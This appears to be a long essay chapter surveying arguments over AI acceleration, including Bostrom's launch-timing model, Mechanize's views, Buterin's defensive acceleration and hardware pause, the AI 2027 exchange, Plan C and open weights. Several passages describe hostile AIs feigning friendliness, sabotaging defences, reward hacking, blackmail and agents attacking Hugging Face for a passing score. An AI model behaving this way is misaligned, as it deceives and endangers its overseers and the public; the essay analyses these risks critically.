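In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the person-affecting view to AI in more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence is dangerous too.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and successful AI would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which at present death rates would mean living about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

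(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Barnett is more cautious than the 97% limit implies, and has said he probably would not cure ageing if doing so raised the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

In practice people can also launch later, when the technology is safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best wait is

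*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁. If the result is negative, waiting has no net benefit. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months.

But Bostrom sets the present death rate at 2.5% a year to match a life expectancy of 40 years. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, the same formula gives an optimal wait of roughly 11 years. The best wait would be a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still far longer than eight months. At Barnett's 4%, launching at once is best under the corrected formula unless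 safety work can cut the risk by more than about 15% a year.

Bostrom's more detailed models include people's impatience, their aversion to risk and the better lives they might lead after a successful launch. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system and use its help. In many cases, the best strategy in his models is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause resembles Greenblatt's, and its main benefit comes from the kind of research that Barnett doubts a pause would produce.

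Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries, require an oppressive system of enforcement or turn into a permanent ban. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, left out that qualification when he headed a summary of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the message that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

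The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and the question of consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

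David Patterson, another commenter under Grace's essay, made a similar point with a hypothetical in which he tells a friend he is going to inject her six-year-old daughter, then does it. The injection has a 10% chance of killing the girl and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200 years. It raises her life expectancy, but nearly any parent would be furious. This is a serious objection to letting a few companies take the risk for everyone. Consent is harder to apply to the choice between speed and delay, because people who are dying now have not agreed to wait either. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch.

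### Why Barnett doubts a sudden takeover

Barnett thinks it unlikely that any single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with their own aims to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, because cooperation would serve them better than war. He suggests that people with genetically enhanced intelligence would also be more likely to work within existing institutions than to attack them.

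Barnett thinks alignment will remain manageable because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. People could therefore train a model slightly more intelligent than themselves, use it to help train the next, and so on. One critic replied that by this logic GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models, and that such chains had not worked for chatbots in experiments.

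*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs strange aims that nobody can predict, just as evolution gave peacocks their tails. They also say that engineers will get only one try, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

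Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they expect its results to be more predictable. They also reject a sharp line between AIs too weak to be dangerous and those too strong to stop. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can still find and correct problems.

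That stage would help, but it may not reveal every problem. An AI with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well while people could still defeat it. The Mechanize founders compare suspecting a friendly AI of this to worrying that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. But developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot's friendliness is weaker evidence of its aims than a colleague's is. The founders also point out that when models have cheated or resorted to blackmail, they behaved more like humans than like aliens, but this is not very reassuring, since humans with great power have done terrible things.

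The founders wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible dangers were those with precedents in existing systems, including reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. The attack on Hugging Face the following July fits this prediction well, because the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI also had a chance to learn from the failure, as the founders would expect, but a more capable group of agents might do irreparable damage.

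Barnett opposes heavy regulation partly because he thinks societies usually restrict new technologies too much. He says he finds it hard to name one that is clearly under-regulated, though a critic suggested gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Barnett also prefers a presumption of liberty because governments have to use coercion to make a whole society cautious. Even if he is right about most technologies, few of them carry a 4% chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 320 million deaths on average, more than five years of deaths from all causes.

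### Mechanize and the inevitability of automation

Barnett's company presents full automation as unavoidable and good. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that inventions arrive soon after the knowledge and materials for them exist, no matter who is working on them. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, but both developed irrigation, currency and professional armies.

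Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can reject a technology when there is a good substitute, as the United States largely did with nuclear power. They think nobody can hold back a technology that offers a large and immediate advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

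Barnett can consistently call automation inevitable and try to speed it up, because his moral argument is about when it arrives. The founders concede that delay and regulation "may be possible", even if giving up the technology is not. But if governments can delay AI, they can also use the delay to make it safer, so inevitability is not an argument against a pause. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that humanity could get better at coordinating and start choosing which technologies to develop.

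In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller largely agrees that technology shapes society, but notes that the founders argue at length that the outcome is inevitable and offer almost no evidence that it will be good. They promise abundance and medical cures without explaining how people would get a share once nobody needed their work. Barnett's hope that trade will keep AIs peaceful therefore has the same problem as Verdon's. Most people would have little to sell except their property, and they would depend on the AIs to respect their right to it.

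Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. In principle, they could develop AI for medicine quickly and hold back general-purpose agents. Barnett doubts this would work, because medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. For example, more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, since hospitals also needed an industry that could supply liquid helium. He also thinks general-purpose agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

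He may be right that narrow tools could not cure ageing, but if they prevented even some deaths, fewer people would die while waiting for safer general-purpose AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

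## Vitalik Buterin and defensive acceleration

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has hugely improved people's lives, and with Barnett that delaying it does great harm. But he thinks AI could wipe out humanity, and he fears what a government or company would do with sole control of it. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is his attempt to deal with both dangers by speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a small group in charge. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential, which here means developing some technologies before others.

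### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He uses a chart of life expectancy to argue that a century of better food, sanitation and medicine far outweighed the two world wars, and that delaying technological progress by a decade would therefore do great harm. But he thinks some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies trying to "maximize profit" will not automatically choose the best ones.

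One reason is that the buyer of a protective technology often gets only part of the benefit. If a school installs air filters, the pupils' grandparents catch fewer infections too, but they pay the manufacturer nothing. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a physicist who writes about technology, points out that safety is often a public good of this kind, which markets undersupply. He says the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have gained in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. The small share that innovators keep, which Andreessen treats as good news for the public, also leads companies to invest too little in protection. Nielsen likes Buterin's vision but complains that Buterin doesn't say how to change the market.

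Buterin regards AI as different from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans. He worries that even if people survived, they would end up as pets. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know more and think better than any human giving it orders, so societies that let machines decide would outperform those that didn't. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. Nielsen replies that computers play chess far better than people, yet people still run the world championship. His example is a fair warning against assuming that skill always leads to control, but chess programs can't persuade people, unlike the adults in Buterin's example.

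Buterin is just as worried about the people who control AI. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar technology could let 500 people, or even five, rule a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army of robots would remove that check.

In polls on social media, Buterin asked whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one group with a decade's head start or delayed by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in each of the nine comparisons, and by at least two to one in seven of them. As Nielsen notes, people who follow a founder of Ethereum already tend to distrust central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

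### How defence supports freedom

Buterin argues that people govern themselves better where defence is easier than attack. His main example is Switzerland, which, like many island states, is hard to invade but easy to trade with. People who can protect themselves have less reason to accept a strong ruler in return for safety.

Buterin found another reason to favour defensive technology while advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds shared projects in the Ethereum community. The scheme let people reward projects they liked but gave them no way to object to harmful ones, so he proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated this. He concluded that decentralised groups are bad at punishing harm, which is why even democratic organisations often leave the job to a central board. If defensive technology prevents the harm, nobody has to decide whom to punish.

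Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four kinds. One is large-scale physical defence, which includes equipment that keeps a society running under attack. For example, the Starlink satellite network kept many Ukrainians online after Russian strikes damaged ground networks. Because one company controls Starlink, it does more for defence than for decentralisation. Another kind is biological defence, which includes far-UVC lamps, whose short-wavelength ultraviolet light destroys viruses in the air but barely penetrates human skin.

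In cyberdefence, Buterin puts much of his hope in cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could check that a visitor is over 18 without learning the visitor's name, so it would have no list of names for hackers to steal. The last kind, information defence, helps people work out what to believe. On the social network X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, so neither a central editor nor a single faction can decide what appears.

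Nielsen doubts that people can neatly sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a country could kill people abroad by withholding a vaccine, though that would not make vaccines offensive. Buterin admits that some technologies are both, but he may not need a sharp line, because someone deciding what to fund can tell that a germ-killing lamp is safer than a method for making viruses more contagious. AI is the hardest to classify, because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first.

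Nielsen worries mainly about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he suspects the only safe course is not to discover them, which d/acc does nothing to ensure. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, but the possibility matters more if AI makes discovery much faster.

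### Liability and a worldwide hardware pause

In a sequel published in January 2025, Buterin partly answered Nielsen's question about markets. He proposed making people legally liable for harm they do with AI, beginning with users, since they decide what a system is for. He expects this to favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own, because customers would not want to be liable for what an unpredictable agent does. Many users could not pay the damages from a disaster, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop and deploy AI.

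His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to anyone whose equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give owners a financial reason to secure their equipment, though it may seem unfair because they are victims too. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of seizing a company's servers and using them to do $1 billion of damage to other people. If the company is liable for that damage, it should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove the risk. If it isn't liable and would lose only $20 million itself, it should spend no more than $200,000.

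The incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. A company worth $100 million cannot lose more than that, however much harm its servers do, so the same risk would justify spending only about $1 million. Compulsory insurance could increase that spending, since insurers would inspect their customers' security. But no insurer could pay for human extinction, and no one would survive to sue.

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would add a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Governments would use it only after signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to act in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Until then, developers could work much as before. He thinks a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a century of complacent work, so even a short pause could be valuable.

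One way to do this would be for manufacturers to build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly digital signatures from three major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. Because the same signatures would work for every machine, the signers could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's.

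The proposal is closer to d/acc than it may seem. In 2023 Buterin criticised plans for a multinational consortium to build superintelligence, partly because it could become a world government. The three signers in his proposal could stop AI but not use it to rule anyone. Each signer could still threaten to shut down every industrial AI system in the world, and a government that gained influence over one of them would share that power. Requiring only two of the three signatures would weaken the threat, but it would also make a pause harder to start, because two signers would have to refuse instead of one.

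Someone would also have to make chipmakers install the device, inspect data centres and punish evasion. This would be easier than for most technologies because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. A handful of governments could therefore impose the rule. But defensive acceleration favours decentralisation, and its last resort would depend on a highly concentrated industry. It would also become harder to use as more countries learned to make their own chips. Chips already in use have no such device, so governments would have to start years before the emergency.

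Evasion would be especially dangerous during a pause, because every covered machine would stop and the remaining 1–10% of computing power would all lie outside the scheme. If this were laptops and games consoles in private homes, nobody could easily combine them to train a leading model. But a state with a secret data centre might suddenly have the most powerful AI in the world, even if the centre held only 1% of the chips that had been running a week earlier.

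### The exchange over AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. The AI wins the trust of the company and the government, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

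Buterin replied that July. He expects AI to take longer, but he accepted most of the story for the sake of argument. He objected that AI 2027 gives the attacker miraculous technology while leaving the defenders much as they are today. If the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could put sensors, germ-killing lamps and filters into buildings by then. People might also wear devices that made and injected treatments as soon as an infection began. Each person would also need a loyal AI, running on their own equipment, to help them resist manipulation.

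In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answered Buterin passage by passage. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence with a company behind it could foil any particular plan, including one that used bioweapons, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his own story. But he objected that there might be no such defender, because in the story nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. He also feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra alignment work to set careful companies back by more than that.

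Tom Davidson commented under the post that a six-month gap was acceptable because it takes years to build new infrastructure and seize power. Whether he is right depends on how fast AI improves. A six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the defender if AI capabilities doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if they doubled every month. At the faster rate, the defender could not rely on filters that had worked against last month's attacks.

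Some followers are now about as far behind as Kokotajlo feared. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Open-weight models that close to the frontier are useful to defenders if AI improves gradually. In the rapid takeoff of *AI 2027*, defenders would need closed models nearer to the frontier, and would have to trust the companies that ran them.

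The computer scientist Abram Demski made a more basic objection in the same discussion, which was that if all the best AIs were hostile and working together, they would be the ones developing the defensive technologies and could supply defences that didn't work. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could catch this by asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences. If the AI had missed a good one, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that might stop it, and that the staff would never agree on whether this was sabotage or a difference of opinion. Davidson's test would help only if the people in charge were already suspicious. In the story they trust the AI, so Buterin's defences would have to be in place before the most capable systems arrived.

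Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's reply, doubted that people would prepare that early. He asked where he could find an AI that talked people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research on viruses, let alone invested heavily in defences. These examples fit Nielsen's point about public goods. They are evidence that societies neglect defence, which is also Buterin's reason for wanting to speed it up.

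### Whether defence can keep up with cheaper attacks

An attack can cost far less than the defence against it and still fail. A software company may spend millions of dollars fixing a flaw that an attacker found for a few hundred, but every customer can then install the fix almost for free. The difference in cost matters less than how much protection a defence has to provide before the attack stops working, which varies from field to field.

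In a flu-like epidemic, defence can be far from perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If lamps and filters halve transmission, and masks and vaccines cut what remains by 40%, the new figure is

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

An outbreak dies out when each group of cases produces a smaller one. To achieve this with a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to ten people, defenders would have to block more than 90% of transmission. If an attacker released the virus in every city at once, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, many people could be exposed before anyone noticed. Lamps and filters already installed in buildings would still protect many of them.

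Computer networks are less forgiving, because an attacker may need only one way in. If a network has 1,000 possible weak points and each has a 0.1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the weak points are independent. Defenders can improve their odds by adding barriers behind the first, and AI can help them search for security flaws before software is released. Buterin's preference for cryptography also makes sense, since a sound mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of attack.

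Yet existing cryptography may soon need replacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that three US government bodies issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Defenders therefore have a replacement, but they still have to install it on a vast number of systems. Mowshowitz thinks that unexpected discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. Such a lead can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. This is a reason for concentrated control in the short run, even though Buterin is right to fear it in the long run.

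Defence also has to include some policing. Nobody can protect a whole city well enough against a nuclear weapon, for example, so governments try to control the materials instead. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because anyone powerful enough to watch for every possible attacker would be dangerous too. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it works, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone would be impractical. Buterin's liability rules and hardware pause suggest that he accepts this to some extent.

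### Plan C and the argument over SURA

Alexander and Buterin fell out over AI strategy in November 2026, after Alexander wrote against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's supporters hold that AI companies worried about alignment must stop work even if their rivals continue, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

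Alexander's first choice is Plan A, an agreed pause that includes governments. He doubts it will happen, and thinks humanity's chances depend heavily on a fallback, Plan C. As Buterin summarizes Plan C, companies that care about alignment extend their lead over the others as far as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and devote all their effort to making one AI safe. They then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander opposes SURA because it would take careful people and companies out of the race that Plan C relies on.

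Buterin objects to Alexander's Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), though he claims only medium confidence in his views. He finds the plan much more thoughtful in tone than cruder talk in the technology industry about winning and dominating, but practically the same in effect, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys race to build something dangerous before the bad guys do.

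Buterin argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's old essays, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for everyone. A lead in AI is also symmetric, since it helps whoever has it. Buterin asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thinks opponents in many conflicts have equally good reasons to believe they are right, so someone who shows them no mercy can lead the world to ruin.

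Plan C does badly on this test because every laboratory can tell itself it is the responsible one. Suppose one company will reach superintelligence in 36 months and another in 42. If both decide they must win and work one and a half times as fast, they will get there in 24 and 28 months. The leader's advantage shrinks from six months to four, and the world has one year less to prepare. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also warned that careful laboratories might treat one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats, and that pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy.

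Even a successful Plan C would leave a few companies deciding what a superintelligence should do for everyone else. According to EconoTimes' summary, Buterin also thinks the large laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth focus too much on their own countries and make no enforceable promises to people elsewhere. A company could carry out Plan C with good intentions and still end up with more power than any government has ever had. "Power grab" therefore fairly describes the result, even if it misrepresents the motives of someone like Alexander.

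In a reply to Buterin, quoted in part in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander stressed that his first choice is a general pause and his second is a pause among careful companies. He rejects surrendering alone if bargaining fails. By analogy, he hates war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

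Ben Pace, who thinks Alexander is badly wrong, offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican citizens learn that drug cartels plan to overthrow the government, and decide to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

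The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine would not endanger humanity by winning its war, but a careful AI company could still lose control of a superintelligence. Alexander's nuclear example is closer, although a country can use missiles as a deterrent without firing them, while Plan C ends with the company releasing its AI. His case therefore depends on how much safer the careful company is. If its AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and its rival's had a 50% chance, helping the careful company would make sense once nothing could stop the race. If the risks were 40% and 50%, people would have much more reason to try to stop both.

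A company could also stop alone without quitting for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its work on more capable models, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no one else pauses. The company would give up less than by quitting, and rivals would have a chance to respond. Irving warns that this could still be hard to arrange, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing too. Mowshowitz also thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, since getting companies to care about alignment and getting the public to understand the danger would help under either plan.

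### Buterin's alternative

Buterin wants many institutions to hold defensive AI so that no single one gains a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists public access to models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders as the other parts of his proposal. He sympathises with developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere, partly because they make other countries less dependent on a few American companies. He offers SURA as one option for people who think their work at a leading laboratory is too dangerous. He says they could also leave quietly or move to work entirely for the public benefit.

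EconoTimes reports that he has also suggested a "transparent sandbox" for powerful models, in which the weights would be physically divided among several jurisdictions. A large model processes each word in a series of steps, so different countries could store the weights for different steps. No country could run the model alone, and any of them could stop it. The arrangement would be slow. If a signal took a fifth of a second to pass through every site, the model could produce only about five words a second for each user, though it could serve many users at once. The arrangement would fail if someone secretly kept a complete copy, and the participating countries could still agree to use the model against everyone else.

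This would share control more widely than Plan C, but it requires the kind of trust that Alexander thinks rivals lack. If the United States and China could agree to divide a superintelligence, they could probably agree to pause as well. Buterin's defensive technologies have an advantage because a country or a hospital can install better filters and safer software without its rivals' agreement.

Spreading AI widely may not keep power spread out for long. In 2023 Buterin doubted Verdon's hope that many competing AIs would hold one another in check. He had seen how hard it was to keep several groups within Ethereum equally strong, and he feared that an AI able to improve itself would pull too far ahead for the balance to be restored. Nielsen agreed, and added that open software gives most people little control in practice, because few have the skill or time to change it. He gave his own open-source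 browser as an example.

Buterin admitted in the same essay that defensive technology did not settle what to do about superintelligence. In the long term, he preferred that people merge with AI, first through tools that extend human thought and later perhaps through direct links between brains and computers. If humans took part in every step of a decision, there would be less reason to hand the planning to a machine that might have other aims. He wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead this work because few people would want a private company able to read and write their thoughts.

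Buterin's own argument about pets makes this plan hard to sustain. If societies that let machines decide outperform those that insist on human control, they should also outperform societies whose machines have to wait for human brains. Merged humans could keep up only if their brains contributed something that machines lacked, or if everyone limited how far independent AIs could go. If their brains added nothing, Buterin would need something like his hardware pause for much longer than a year or two, and his three signers would start to resemble the world government he wants to avoid.

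## The dispute over releasing model weights

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Much of the American technology industry objected. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies behind the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that by September Washington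 had debated a ban and decided against it.

Accelerationists defend open weights on grounds of liberty, competition and safety. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Cheap access to last year's models would satisfy someone who cares about competition, for example, but not someone who thinks citizens need AI as strong as the government's.

### What release allows

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, so a hospital could use it without sending patient records to another company. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that users can adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing power and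 count on it staying the same, because the developer cannot change or retire their copy. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Open weights give users less than open-source software does. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases, and none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so users could alter the finished models but not rebuild them.

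A company that publishes its weights permanently gives up control of the model. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can issue a warning or a safer version, but nobody has to install the new one. A company that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later if withholding them proves to be a mistake, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, though people who could have used the model go without it in the meantime.

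### The right to own AI

Verdon proposes a "Second Amendment for AI" as a safeguard against domination by one government or company. The name refers to the US constitutional right to keep and bear arms. In a December 2024 interview with Reason, he also discussed why he thinks open-source AI needs no regulation.

A right to own AI would stop the state from punishing people for having computers or for running and sharing models. It would not require anyone to publish weights, just as a right to own a printing press does not require authors to hand over their manuscripts. Verdon's argument therefore counts against a ban, but Anthropic could keep all its models closed without violating that right.

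The comparison with weapons also suggests a limit. American law lets people own rifles but not nuclear weapons, because a rifle's owner can kill only a limited number of people before someone stops them. Appealing to liberty cannot settle whether a particular model is more like a rifle or a nuclear weapon, because that is a factual question. Verdon could say that governments will always exaggerate the danger to keep the best models for themselves. That is a good reason to want independent tests, but it does not show that every model would pass them.

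### Competition and start-ups

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. The letter his firm signed in 2026 makes a more detailed economic case that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers change suppliers without losing what they have built.

Open models compete on price. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open and Chinese, cost 28 cents. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged the newest open models capable of much of the programming work behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They noted that these models' success had raised fears about the leading laboratories'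 profit margins.

Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture fits only some of this dispute. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of capture. Yet OpenAI soon signed the letter defending open weights. Forlini suspects that most of the positions reflect business interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, firms that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap, and OpenAI may fear letting the government decide which models a company can offer. On this account, self-interest can lead a large laboratory to oppose restrictions as easily as to support them.

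The competition argument has merit, but it applies mostly to products built on models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), which also raises concerns about closed laboratories, puts the cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. A start-up that builds on a free model no longer depends on one supplier's prices, but it still needs somebody to keep paying for new models and giving them away. Most of the benefit would also remain if a model's release were delayed. A model that comes out six months after its closed rival can still force prices down, so someone who cares mainly about competition has little reason to oppose a safety test that takes a few weeks.

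### Safety through wide access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks that restricting access to AI is itself dangerous. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, May 2023) argues that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) builds on this to argue against licensing AI developers.

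Howard compares AI models to computers and pens, general-purpose tools that nobody can make impossible to misuse. He argues that a rule requiring models to be safe would therefore, in practice, keep the public away from the weights and leave them with a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few with full access could retrain the models and use them to build better ones, which would extend their lead. Everyone who wanted power would then try to steal the weights or take over the organisations that held them. Howard concludes that licensing would create a dangerous elite without keeping AI from criminals. He would rather regulate risky uses of AI, require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

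He supports this by arguing that licensing is unnecessary if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, and that if AI doesn't stop, licensing puts humanity's most powerful technology in a few hands. But this leaves out models that can help someone break into a hospital's network without making their owner stronger than a state. The models of 2026 are roughly at this stage, and a compulsory test for them could prevent serious harm without creating a ruling elite.

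Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Howard could count a test as a use, but then his rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratories, which is much closer to the regulation he opposes.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is less worried about AI itself than about who controls it. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies in California or China to decide what those assistants say. He wants many assistants for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers. He has also dismissed the fear that language models could wipe out humanity, because he thinks they understand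 the physical world poorly and cannot really plan.

LeCun's point about newspapers is persuasive, and it holds as long as open models are good enough to inform people. His confidence about planning looks less justified after a year in which AI agents organised attacks on computer networks. He may still be right that language models will never become superintelligent, but criminals can do harm with models that are far less capable than that.

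Buterin's support for open weights is more conditional. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he contrasts people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution with people who think superintelligence could be less than three years away. He finds it natural for the first group to want to share AI with all humanity, and for the second to be horrified that anyone is building it. According to EconoTimes, he thinks published weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people the tools to defend themselves. He also suggests dividing a powerful model's weights among several countries, which responds to the second group's fears. That model's weights could not also be published, because nobody can divide control of a file that anyone can download. To combine the two ideas, Buterin needs to set a level of capability above which countries share control of a model's weights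 instead of the weights being published.

### When one malicious user is enough

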